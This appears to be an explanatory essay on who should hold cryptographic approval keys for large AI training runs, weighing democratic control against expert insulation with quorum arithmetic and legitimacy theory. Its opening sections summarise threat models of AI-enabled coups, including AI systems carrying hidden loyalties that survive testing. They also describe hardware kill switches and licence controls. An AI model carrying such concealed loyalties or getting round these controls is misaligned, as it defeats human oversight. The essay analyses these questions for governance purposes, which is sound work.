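# Democratic legitimacy versus technocratic insulation of AI compute keyholders

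## What AI compute keyholders are and why their legitimacy is disputed

An AI compute keyholder is a person or institution whose approval a developer needs before running a large AI computation, either because the law requires it or because the hardware will not work without it. Several researchers have proposed such an arrangement, mostly as a safeguard against reckless or malicious use of very capable AI, but no government or company has yet put one into practice. The proposals are fairly specific about chips and signatures but much vaguer about who the keyholders should be, who should choose them, and to whom they should answer.

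### Compute, keys and quorums

"Compute" is short for computing power. To train an AI model, developers pass very large amounts of text, images or other data through a cluster of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. This process is called a training run. Using the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, and a developer may run many copies at once.

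*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing hardware more easily than anything else that goes into AI. Frontier compute, the large clusters that train and run the most capable models, takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Officials can count the operations a chip performs. A few firms dominate several steps in making the chips.

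A cryptographic key is a long secret number. Its holder can use it to sign a digital file, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. A chip can perform the same check. If the manufacturer builds several people's public keys into a chip, and the chip starts a job only when enough of those people have signed it, they jointly control what the chip does. The quorum rule, written m-of-n, fixes how many is enough: at least m of the n keyholders must sign. (Some signature schemes reveal which members signed and others hide it, a technical choice with political consequences.)

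### Who would sign, in the main proposals

Sastry and colleagues describe dividing control over a "start switch" for large computations among several parties, or giving it to a third party. Digital votes and vetoes would decide how people use large amounts of compute, and chips would start a job only after every party had signed it. In a domestic scheme, the signatories might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They would need to know enough about a proposed run to judge it, but some of those details are commercially or personally sensitive. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim about the run is true without revealing the facts behind it. They call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios, and they disagree among themselves about whether the mechanisms in their paper are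 desirable.

The precedent for AI compute keyholders is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when several authorised people take part. The mechanics are similar, but the comparison is weaker on judgement because compute keyholders would have to decide whether an order is wise. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the officers who handle the codes only authenticate that order.

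*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed hardware design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second component, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys, and its makers could also set it to destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could require an operating licence, which is a signed file valid for a limited time. Without it, the chip would not perform certain actions, such as a very large training run. Authorities might license a developer that had passed an audit, or approve a single run.

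The time limit matters because an owner who controls the cables can intercept a message telling the chip to stop, but cannot forge a licence renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider letting the licence expire the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. They set out options for who signs the licence but do not choose among them. The design might require a licence from any one government in a set, from a majority of them, or from all of them.

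Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international project that set up the first global communications satellite network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 operations.

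Votes would be allocated by investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, with the remainder going to later investors and to countries in good standing. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, since all other members would hold at most 48 per cent, but it could not pass one alone. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the requirement for founders' agreement. Under that draft, the United States could in principle reach two-thirds with the votes of countries that invested later, without the support of any other founder.

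Two hardware checks would reinforce the voting. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and all of them would have kill switches accessible to the leadership of every founding member. The switches are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists, which suggests that one leader could use them alone, though the plan does not specify this. If technically feasible, the model's weights would also be encrypted and divided among the founders, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The author calls the plan work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. A companion note, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, does not claim that a multilateral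 project is the right approach, and leaves membership and voting shares to future work.

None of this hardware is ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale of feasibility and gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative", because no prototype exists. Engineers still have to work out how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what the system should do when a signatory fails to respond. How to select the signatories is also unresolved, but that is not an engineering question. Ansari also judges that the main objection to remote-disable powers in general is political, since many states will not accept a switch that gives someone else leverage over them. Ansari cites an estimate that the enforcement hardware these schemes would depend on would take eighteen months to four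 years to develop, and about four more years to be in enough of the world's chips. That leaves time to design the institution, but there is little sign so far that anyone has done so.

### Why anyone wants keyholders

Part of the case for requiring two or more keyholders is ordinary caution, because several people are less likely to make the same mistake or share the same malice than one person is to err or act maliciously alone. Sastry and colleagues warn that a lone actor could take a step that harms everyone.

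The other part concerns political power, and the fullest version of it is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Its starting point is that even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers must obey, civil servants must administer, workers must turn up, and any of them can refuse. AI that could replace those people would remove that check. The report identifies three ways in which this could help a very small group, or a single person, to seize a state:

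- Leaders could fill the army and the bureaucracy with AI systems loyal to them alone.
- Someone inside an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty that survives testing and passes from each generation of systems to the next.
- A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

Forethought thinks heads of state, leaders of frontier AI projects and military officials are the most likely to try to seize power. The risk extends to established democracies. Forethought's report, published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than the systems of that time, surpassing the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power. Readers who think such systems are far off will find the argument for keyholders weaker.

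Joint approval addresses the third danger most directly, because an executive who wants to use a whole cluster for a private purpose needs signatures from people outside the conspiracy. It does less against hidden loyalties. Keyholders who sign at the start of a run are approving a plan, and the loyalty may emerge only in the finished model, if auditors can find it at all. Requiring approval for new training runs would also do little about a loyal AI workforce that somebody had already trained and installed, unless the keyholders controlled inference as well.

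Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks require it, and to make any central project secure against coups. Keyholders only partly fit that advice, because they divide control of the switch but also create a single switch worth capturing. Sastry and colleagues say nearly the same of their own proposal, which can be seen as spreading power or as giving an enormous amount of it to each party with a veto.

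### The dilemma

If keyholders answer to voters, either directly or through the politicians who appoint and dismiss them, whoever wins elections can eventually fill the seats with allies. That would be tolerable if company executives were the only people to fear, but Forethought's list also includes heads of state, who in a democracy gain office through elections. An elected leader could therefore take control of the board, which would then no longer constrain that leader.

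The law could instead insulate keyholders from politicians through long terms, protection from dismissal and a ban on instructions from ministers. This would obstruct a president trying to seize power, but it would also let a few unelected people decide which of the most capable AI systems may exist, and citizens who disliked their decisions could not remove them. The industry could still capture the keyholders, who will depend on developers for technical information and may well have worked for them.

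Which of these faults seems worse depends partly on whether people think authority rests on the consent of the governed, good results or fair procedure. It also depends on how such bodies behave in practice. Nobody has yet run a board of compute keyholders, so most of the evidence has to come from central banks, election commissions, nuclear agencies and other institutions that only partly resemble one.

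The dilemma is less severe if the keyholders have little power, so the kind of power they have matters. They may have a power to refuse, which lets them stop a computation that somebody else has proposed, or a power to command, which lets them decide which model to train, whose instructions it follows and who may use it. Forethought's kill switches are a power to refuse, while its voting rules are a power to command because they settle when the model is released and what constraints apply to the values developers train into it. A captured board that can only refuse cannot build a tyrant's AI system, but it can approve one that the tyrant's engineers have proposed and deny compute to the tyrant's rivals.

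The power to refuse can also become a power to make demands. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips that lock down unless a group of states signs a software update every few months. A state could then withhold its signature to extract concessions on unrelated matters. A keyholder who can let every existing chip lapse has much more leverage than one who can only block a new training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the current software. Small clusters and models already approved as safe could also remain free to run regardless, which they compare to a bill of rights. They also report the contrary view, that every major stakeholder should have a veto because the whole world bears the risk.

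### Seven members, five signatures

A hypothetical seven-member board illustrates these trade-offs. A covered run, meaning any computation large enough to need approval, starts only when five members sign, so three refusals block it. The board's only power is to refuse runs, and it cannot propose its own or direct how a developer uses the results.

Such a board can wrongly release a computation, approving one it should have refused, such as one that trains a system with a concealed loyalty to its maker. It can also wrongly block a computation it should have approved. Wrongful releases are more frightening, and they may be impossible to undo once copies of a model have spread. Wrongful blocks are easier to overlook because no one sees the benefits that were lost, but they can also do harm. Sastry and colleagues note that vetoes meant to protect people have blocked progress towards the goals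 they were supposed to serve.

Under an m-of-n rule, it takes m members to cause a wrongful release and n − m + 1 to cause a wrongful block. Each extra required signature therefore raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one. The table shows the results for a board of seven whose members judge independently and each get one case in five wrong in either direction. The error rate is invented for illustration.

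| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | Chance that a safe run does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 | 79% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0.001% | 79% |

The five-of-seven rule strongly favours caution. With these numbers, it stops about one safe run in seven and lets through about one dangerous run in two hundred. The top row matches one option for operating licences, in which any one state's signature is enough. Aarne and Petrie observe that disabling somebody's chips then requires all the states to agree. The bottom row is the unanimous start switch.

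A unanimity rule lets any one keyholder block a decision, so its effect depends on what the signatures authorize. If signatures are needed to start a run, the most cautious member decides. Aarne and Petrie mainly consider signatures that add new restrictions to chips already running, and in that case the member most willing to take risks decides.

The percentages in the table hold only if the seven keyholders decide independently, which they no longer do once the board is captured. If one party, company or president controls five seats, the board will release whatever that patron wants, and the figure of half of one per cent no longer applies. Control of three seats is enough to block a release.

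## Choosing a standard of legitimacy for a body that can say no

If the seven-member board refuses a run, the developer will want to know what gives the board the right to do so. Political scientists have developed three kinds of answer, mostly in debates about the European Union, whose institutions also make binding decisions over which voters have limited control.

### Input, output and throughput

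The political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input and output legitimacy in 1970. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part, chiefly by electing representatives who turn their demands into laws, and output legitimacy comes from laws that solve people's problems. Scharpf thought a democracy needs both. He thought the EU had to rely on output legitimacy because Europeans do not elect an EU government and do not think of themselves as a single people, though he later came to doubt its output legitimacy too.

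A few scholars have defended the EU mainly on its output. Giandomenico Majone pointed to the performance of its independent regulators, and Andrew Moravcsik to its checks and balances. Schmidt (2013) objects in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that neither independence nor a large number of vetoes guarantees good decisions. Scharpf himself had described a "joint decision trap", in which many governments must agree before anything happens and the resulting policies are often poor.

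Schmidt also thinks both standards leave out what happens between the vote and the result. She calls the quality of that process throughput legitimacy. To have it, the seven-member board would need effective decision rules, an outside forum to which members must explain themselves, and records that citizens can read. Outsiders would also need access to the members, and no single group, such as the developers, should get most of that access.

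Good results can make up for a lack of participation, and participation can make up for mediocre results. Schmidt argues that throughput is different, because good procedure does little to raise a body's standing, while bad procedure can ruin it. Her EU example is the Santer Commission of the 1990s, whose French member, Édith Cresson, signed a large contract for her own dentist to do research on HIV. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's successful negotiations on the euro and on admitting new members, and gave critics another reason to call the EU undemocratic. Similarly, a keyholder who took a consultancy fee from a developer could discredit the whole body, even if the other six were honest.

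The comparison with the EU is loose, because EU institutions write general rules for whole economies, while the board would rule on one application at a time, much as a licensing agency does. The three standards still apply to the board, since they cover any body that binds people who did not choose its members.

### Deserving obedience and getting it

Each standard can support two different claims. Normative legitimacy concerns whether a body deserves obedience, judged against principles such as justice and democracy. Sociological legitimacy concerns whether people believe it uses its authority appropriately. A board could have either without the other. For example, voters might support a board that a popular president had packed with allies and resent a scrupulous one that blocked a medical AI model they wanted.

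Sociological legitimacy usually matters because people who believe in an institution obey it even when its decisions hurt them. Keyholders would need less of it from developers, because a chip that will not start without five signatures forces them to comply whatever they think. Keyholders would mainly need it from legislators, who can repeal the scheme; from voters, who can elect legislators who promise to repeal it; and from foreign governments, which can buy or build chips without the lock.

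Research on AI governance also has to keep empirical and normative questions apart. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes empirical work, which maps and explains existing arrangements, from normative work, which measures their procedures and outcomes against ideals. An opinion survey is empirical, so it can show that people would accept a board, but whether they ought to accept it requires a normative argument.

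### Procedure as an excuse

One criticism of throughput legitimacy is that it suits unelected bodies too well. Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, argues that the concept has fuzzy borders and "lends itself to apologetic uses" as a standard for technocratic institutions outside majority control. An unelected board of keyholders could, for example, hold hearings, publish minutes and audit its members' finances, then present all this as a substitute for anyone's consent.

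Steffek also doubts that people are angry about procedure. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) quotes him attributing the EU's crisis of legitimacy to its failures on migration and economic stagnation, which populist movements have turned into disputes about identity and fair distribution. He thinks procedural fine-tuning is unlikely to address these disputes. Parker, another critic in the same exchange, adds that what people can say in a consultation depends on who gets to take part.

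Schmidt and Wood concede a good deal of this. They reply that the critics ask too much of throughput, which can complement good results and adequate political input but never replace them. On that view, the board with the hearings and the minutes has not met the objection, because it still lacks consent. The reply works by definition. In practice, the temptation to substitute fair procedure for consent remains, because a board can produce fair procedure on its own but needs other people to give consent.

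### Why refusals earn little credit

A keyholder's good decisions are unusually hard to see. When the board approves a training run, people can judge the resulting model, although they might miss a concealed loyalty. When the board refuses a run, there is no model to judge, so the public cannot tell whether the refusal was right. The developer has a strong incentive to say that the model would have been safe and useful, and the board may be unable to answer without publishing commercial secrets or instructions for something dangerous.

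At the error rates used earlier for the five-of-seven rule, a board can do the job its designers gave it and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose developers propose a hundred runs and five are dangerous. The board will almost always stop all five, but it will also stop 15 per cent of the ninety-five safe ones, or about fourteen. Roughly three-quarters of its refusals are therefore mistakes. Correct refusals outnumber mistaken ones only if more than about one proposal in eight is dangerous, and nobody outside the board would know the true share. Nor could an outsider easily distinguish this board from one that had refused nineteen proposals at random.

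Regulators of other products have part of the same problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six AI governance arrangements against standards from political theory. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use machine learning received the top mark for accountability, partly because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. That database records harm from devices on the market but cannot record harm to patients who went without a device the agency turned down.

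Some evidence about refusals may arrive late. A developer in another country might carry out a similar run, or the original applicant might return with a safer plan that the board approves. Auditors could also add test proposals with known flaws to the board's caseload. None of this evidence would settle a dispute in the week of a refusal, when the board most needs support.

Schmidt and Wood call throughput indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term and political input is remote, and a veto fits that description well. But if Schmidt is right about the asymmetry, good procedure will mostly protect the board from disgrace and win it little support. Keyholders could then draw positive support mainly from input, probably through the decision to create the board and set its rules, since voters cannot follow individual applications.

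### What people reward in experiments

Survey experiments test part of this reasoning. *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment with 5,000 respondents in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between invented arrangements whose features varied at random, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. The experiment tested the theory of "stealth democracy", according to which citizens care about what government decides and hardly at all about how it decides.

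Output influenced respondents' choices most. Input and throughput also raised support, largely regardless of how good the output was, which counts against the stealth theory. Input, but not throughput, mattered somewhat more when the body had a lot of formal authority. A board able to stop any frontier training run would have a great deal of authority, so this finding supports giving voters some say over the board.

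The positive effect of throughput seems to conflict with Schmidt's claim that good procedure adds little legitimacy, but both may be right. Respondents in an experiment read a description of the procedure before they choose, whereas most citizens learn how a regulator works only when a scandal puts it in the news. If that explains the difference, fair procedure could give a board some legitimacy, but only among people who had heard about the procedure.

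*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) examines bodies that operate beyond the nation state, as some keyholder schemes would. It reports a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in nationally representative samples from Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to treatment and control groups and asked them to judge the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the UN's climate convention. Procedure and performance both affected how legitimate people thought these bodies were, and within each, democratic, technocratic and fair qualities all mattered. The range of qualities that mattered was broadest for the IMF, narrower for the Security Council and narrowest for the climate body.

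The climate result is a reason to doubt that good institutional design will win acceptance. According to *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, attitudes to climate bodies more likely depend on people's existing beliefs and on cultural conflict. Opinion on AI could harden in the same way, and the details of the board would then persuade few people. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say, for example through vetoes. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would probably lose perceived legitimacy in the same way because of its American majority.

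Two other conjoint experiments bear on whether the public would defend a board against capture. Werner and Snagovsky's *Do voters support democracy at all costs?* tested whether Australian and British voters would tolerate breaches of democratic norms by a leader whose policies they shared. Voters valued both democracy and policy, but they were prepared to forgo democratic governance. An elected leader who packed the board could therefore keep the support of many people who dislike the packing. *Reform preferences and the conflict over Europe* covers 12,000 respondents in six EU states. Its results largely confirm that supporters and opponents of integration both favour better input, output and throughput, but divide over changes to who holds power. A keyholder scheme would involve both kinds of change, so people who agree on fair procedures may still disagree about creating the board.

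None of these experiments concerned AI or a body whose only power is to refuse, which matters most for the finding about output. Strebel and colleagues could vary the quality of results in their descriptions, but nobody could tell the public how good the results of a run that never took place would have been. Keyholders would therefore find good results, which mattered most to the respondents, the hardest quality to demonstrate.

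### Rating three forms of the board

A scorecard can compare three forms of the seven-member board. In the first, a minister who answers to the legislature appoints the members and can dismiss them at will. In the second, a selection panel appoints technical experts for long terms, and they can be removed early only for misconduct or neglect. In the third, parties nominate the members, and no party may hold more than four seats.

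The table uses Rost's four grades: strong, adequate, strained and failing. The grades Rost assigned were one analyst's judgements, offered as hypotheses for others to check. The grades here rest on even less evidence, because no such board exists. The questions and signs are more useful than the grades, because a critic can use them to dispute a grade.

| Standard and form | Grade | Test question | Observable sign |
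|---|---|---|---|
| Input, minister | Strong | Can voters remove the person who answers for a refusal? | A new government changes the members or the rules |
| Input, expert | Strained | Can the legislature change the board's mandate? | Legislators debate the mandate and vote on it every few years |
| Input, party-balanced | Adequate | Do the losers of an election still have someone on the board? | Share of voters whose party nominated a member |
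| Output, minister | Strained, or failing if the government is the danger | Does the board ever refuse something the government wants? | Refusal rates for government and private projects of similar risk |
| Output, expert | Adequate | Can members tell dangerous proposals from safe ones? | Scores on test proposals with planted flaws |
| Output, party-balanced | Strained | Does the evidence move members more than their party does? | How often votes split along party lines |
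| Throughput, minister | Strained | Does every instruction from the minister leave a written trace? | Published directions, with reasons |
| Throughput, expert | Strained | Do people outside the industry get a hearing? | Meeting logs and members' past employers |
| Throughput, party-balanced | Adequate | Do all members see the same evidence and explain their disagreements? | Dissents that address that evidence |

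Several of these signs can mislead. A new government may replace the members to put its friends on the board, and the body would then get the top grade for input just as its capture began. Planted flaws test skill but are a poor measure of independence, because seven experts from the same laboratory might pass easily and still favour their old employer. Meeting logs show who attended but not who was persuaded. The logs are still worth keeping, since Coen and Katsaitis, whose work Schmidt and Wood discuss, used this kind of evidence to show that think tanks dominated hearings in the European Parliament.

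The grades measure how far a board meets the three standards, but finding out whether the public agrees requires a survey. *Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance* (2023) presents a short one, tested on 4,583 people, with two questions each on input, throughput and output. Pollsters could put similar questions separately to supporters of the governing party and of the opposition, because a board that only the governing party's supporters trusted would have a good average score but would not last long.

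### What a designer has to rank

No column has the best grade in every row, and improving one grade often lowers another. If the board consults everyone with an interest in a run, it becomes more inclusive but slower. Openness can also damage results. Schmidt and Wood report that the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro countries in difficulty, withholds information for fear of tipping off the markets and hurting the countries it is trying to help. Similarly, a board that fully explained a refusal might show other developers how to build what it had refused.

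Schmidt's asymmetry suggests treating procedure as a minimum that the board must meet first. Hearings cannot make up for missing consent, but a bribe or a hidden instruction can discredit a board that has both consent and a good record. Above that minimum, the designer still has to choose between input and output. Putting output first means asking the public to trust results it can seldom check, while putting input first means accepting that an election may give control of the board to someone it was supposed to restrain. People will judge that choice by what they are used to. Schmidt notes that federal systems such as Germany and the United States may accept institutions that block a majority more readily than unitary states such as France and the United Kingdom.

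Voters could also control the board's mandate without controlling its individual decisions. This is roughly how Schmidt explains why people accept independent agencies within nation states. The agencies work in the "shadow of politics", because elected politicians created them and can alter them or their decisions. The EU's rules make such changes to its own bodies almost impossible. A keyholder board could be just as hard to change if a treaty fixed its powers, or if manufacturers built its members' public keys permanently into the chips. To keep the board under political control, a legislature that changed the law would also need a way to change which signatures the hardware accepts.

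## Making keyholders answer to voters

Even if a legislature can rewrite the board's mandate, seven people still decide on each run. The argument that voters should also control the people who make such decisions predates AI, and its best-known version is about nuclear weapons.

### Dahl's argument against guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the political theorist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had left some of their government's gravest decisions to a small group of officials and specialists. He called this guardianship, after Plato's proposal that people trained in wisdom and virtue should rule. Nuclear strategy looks like a strong case for guardianship, because it is highly technical and a mistake could kill millions.

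Dahl first replies that a guardian would need both technical and moral judgement, because choices about catastrophic risk involve both. A physicist can estimate how many people would die if a warhead hit a city. But whether a government may threaten to fire it is not a question of physics, so the physicist has no more authority on it than any other citizen.

A keyholder's decision divides in the same way. Suppose a training run would do good B if it went well and harm L if it went badly, and the chance of it going badly is p. On average, approving the run does more good than harm if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or equivalently if p is below B/(B + L). Suppose experts estimate p at 1 in 1,000. A keyholder who considers the harm 99 times as large as the benefit would approve the run, since any chance below 1 in 100 is acceptable to her. A colleague who considers it 9,999 times as large would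 refuse, because he would accept only chances below 1 in 10,000. Both accept the experts' estimate, so further testing of the model will not settle their disagreement.

Experts also disagree widely about p, and people who fear AI may estimate the danger higher than people who are building it, which makes even the technical part of the decision less purely technical. A critic of Dahl could fairly object to asking voters about individual runs, on the grounds that voters cannot weigh harms they do not understand. The objection is weaker against letting voters choose who decides, as they routinely do for wars and epidemics.

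Finally, Dahl argued that even if some people have better moral judgement than the rest, somebody would still have to identify them and put them in office. They would then have to stay benign, although power tempts people to serve themselves and nobody could remove them if they did. Dahl accepted that citizens may delegate technical work to experts, but he objected to handing over authority that citizens could not take back.

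The American guardians of nuclear weapons served an elected president, but Dahl still considered the arrangement guardianship because citizens and most of their representatives had hardly taken part in the decisions. By that test, keyholders would not be democratic just because an elected politician appointed them. The nuclear comparison is looser in other respects. The government owns its warheads and plans their use in secret, while the board would rule on applications from private companies whose products many voters use. A board that can only refuse also has less power to abuse than a guardian who commands an arsenal, so the danger of corruption is somewhat smaller.

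### Letting those at risk set the risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related argument about researchers who study human extinction. They argue that much of the field rests on a "techno-utopian approach", which places great value on a huge, technologically advanced future population, and that few people outside the field share this outlook. These values, which the public has never had a chance to accept or reject, affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend.

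A keyholder who counts trillions of future people among the possible victims will set L in the formula so high that almost no run is acceptable. Another with the same values may think advanced AI will bring those people into existence, count them in B, and approve almost any run. If the selectors drew all seven members from one small intellectual community, the board's attitude to risk could depend on which of these views was fashionable there.

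Many people conclude that those who bear a risk should set its level. The principle is appealing here because a developer's owners would collect much of the profit from a successful run but bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. A national scheme would satisfy the principle only partly, since keyholders who answered to American voters, for example, would represent about 4 per cent of the people at risk. A treaty body could represent more of them, but each voter would have less direct influence on the decision.

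Democratic control does not guarantee caution either. People with incurable diseases might accept more risk than experts would if a model seemed likely to lead to new treatments. Supporters of democratic control have to accept that result too, and anyone who would not wants cautious guardians to decide instead of voters.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 is the clearest current plan for giving this power to an elected government. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the US Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both are still in committee.

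The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also ban some systems with what it calls precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Other powerful systems would need approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the House version, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, an AI system generally counts as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project. The department's secretary would adjust the House threshold every year. Until the department had all its staff and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system,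 or deploy one that was not already released.

Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that they would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release. The final approval improves on a scheme that licenses only the training run, because officials could also check the finished model for hidden loyalties.

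Besides refusing permission, the department could order developers to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit intellectual property, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

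The bill divides the moral choices between Congress and the secretary. Congress would define superintelligence in the statute. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes only systems that exceed human performance across "most domains". A model that merely equalled people at many tasks might be illegal under the first wording and legal under the second. Voters can hold legislators responsible for this choice because it is public and legislators have to vote on it.

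Voters would have much less control over the threshold for advanced AI, since the secretary could change it without a vote in Congress. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires Congress to approve any change to the definition, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of legislation.

Scientists would advise the department on scientific and technical matters through a board. This is close to the division of labour Dahl's argument supports, in which experts estimate and a political appointee decides. Sanders has described the plan differently, promising safety rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country". Scientists can measure how much a model helps somebody trying to make a pathogen, but how much help is too much is partly a moral question. If the secretary signed whatever the scientists wrote, the scientists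 would be guardians in practice.

### From the voter to the secretary

The sponsors describe the department as cabinet-level. In the usual arrangement, voters choose a president through the Electoral College, the president nominates a secretary, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time. Officials below the secretary would examine the applications, so a voter who disliked a decision would have to influence it through several other people.

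Each link between voters and keyholders weakens the voters' influence. Voters choose a president based on taxes, immigration, abortion and many other issues besides AI, so the winner may have little idea what they wanted on training runs. A candidate can win without the most votes nationwide, as happened in 2000 and 2016. A second-term president cannot run again and need not fear the next election. The Senate gives Wyoming as many votes on the nominee as California.

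President Trump opposes much of what the bill would do. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. In September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If the bill became law during his term, a president who wants the United States to build superintelligence first could fire the official enforcing the ban on it.

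Such a president would still have a reason to set up the department, because the pause would continue until it was ready, but he would have less reason to set it up well. A loyal secretary could write weak rules and declare the department fully staffed. Every large department has vacancies, so someone would have to decide what counts as fully staffed. The secretary could then raise the threshold so that fewer runs needed permission. None of this would break the chain of accountability, since an elected president would be getting what he wanted from his appointee.

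In November 2026, voters elected a Democratic majority to Congress. Under this arrangement, that majority could question the secretary, cut the department's budget or pass a stricter law, which the president could veto. But it could not replace the secretary with its own choice, and voters who wanted a different secretary would normally have to wait until after the 2028 presidential election.

Giving one person the decision also removes the protection of a quorum. At the invented error rate used earlier, a single secretary would wrongly release 20 per cent of dangerous runs, against about 0.5 per cent for the seven-member board. The department's two approvals would help only if the second review caught errors that the first had missed. But voters know whom to blame when one named politician decides, whereas the members of a board can blame each other.

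### When the winner is the danger

The main objection to electing or politically appointing keyholders is that the person they are meant to restrain may win the election. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a president with an obedient secretary would have legal access to every leading laboratory's data centres and the means to disable a rival's systems. Seven separately elected keyholders would be somewhat safer, but a surge of support for one party could give it all seven seats.

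In Hungary, one election gave the winners enough power to replace the constitution. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won about 53 per cent of the party-list vote and two-thirds of the seats in a single-chamber parliament. The new majority enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to fifteen and changed the nomination rules so that it no longer needed opposition support. The court is a reasonable comparison for the board because both exist largely to block others' proposals. The takeover would have been harder in a country with two legislative chambers and independent regional governments.

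One reply is to divide the keys among separately elected branches. A president, an upper house and a lower house might each choose some of the keyholders, and a release would need signatures from all three groups. James Madison expected politicians in different branches to defend their own powers against each other. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that this rivalry depends mainly on whether different parties control the branches. From January 2025 the Republicans held the presidency, the Senate and the House, so all three groups of keyholders could easily have been loyal to the same party. Voters could change that in the 2026 midterms, but those came nearly two years later, long enough to complete several training runs.

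A second option is to reserve seats for the opposition, and a third is to elect keyholders at different times. The table shows how many consecutive elections a party would have to win to control the board under various arrangements, assuming it starts with no seats, wins every seat open to it and can rely on its members to obey.

| How the seven seats are filled | Wins needed to release any run (five seats) | Wins needed to block any run (three seats) |
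|---|---|---|
| All at one election, winner takes all | 1 | 1 |
| Four for the winner, three for the runner-up | Never, by winning elections alone | 1 |
| Two, two and three at successive elections | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| One at each election | 5 | 3 |

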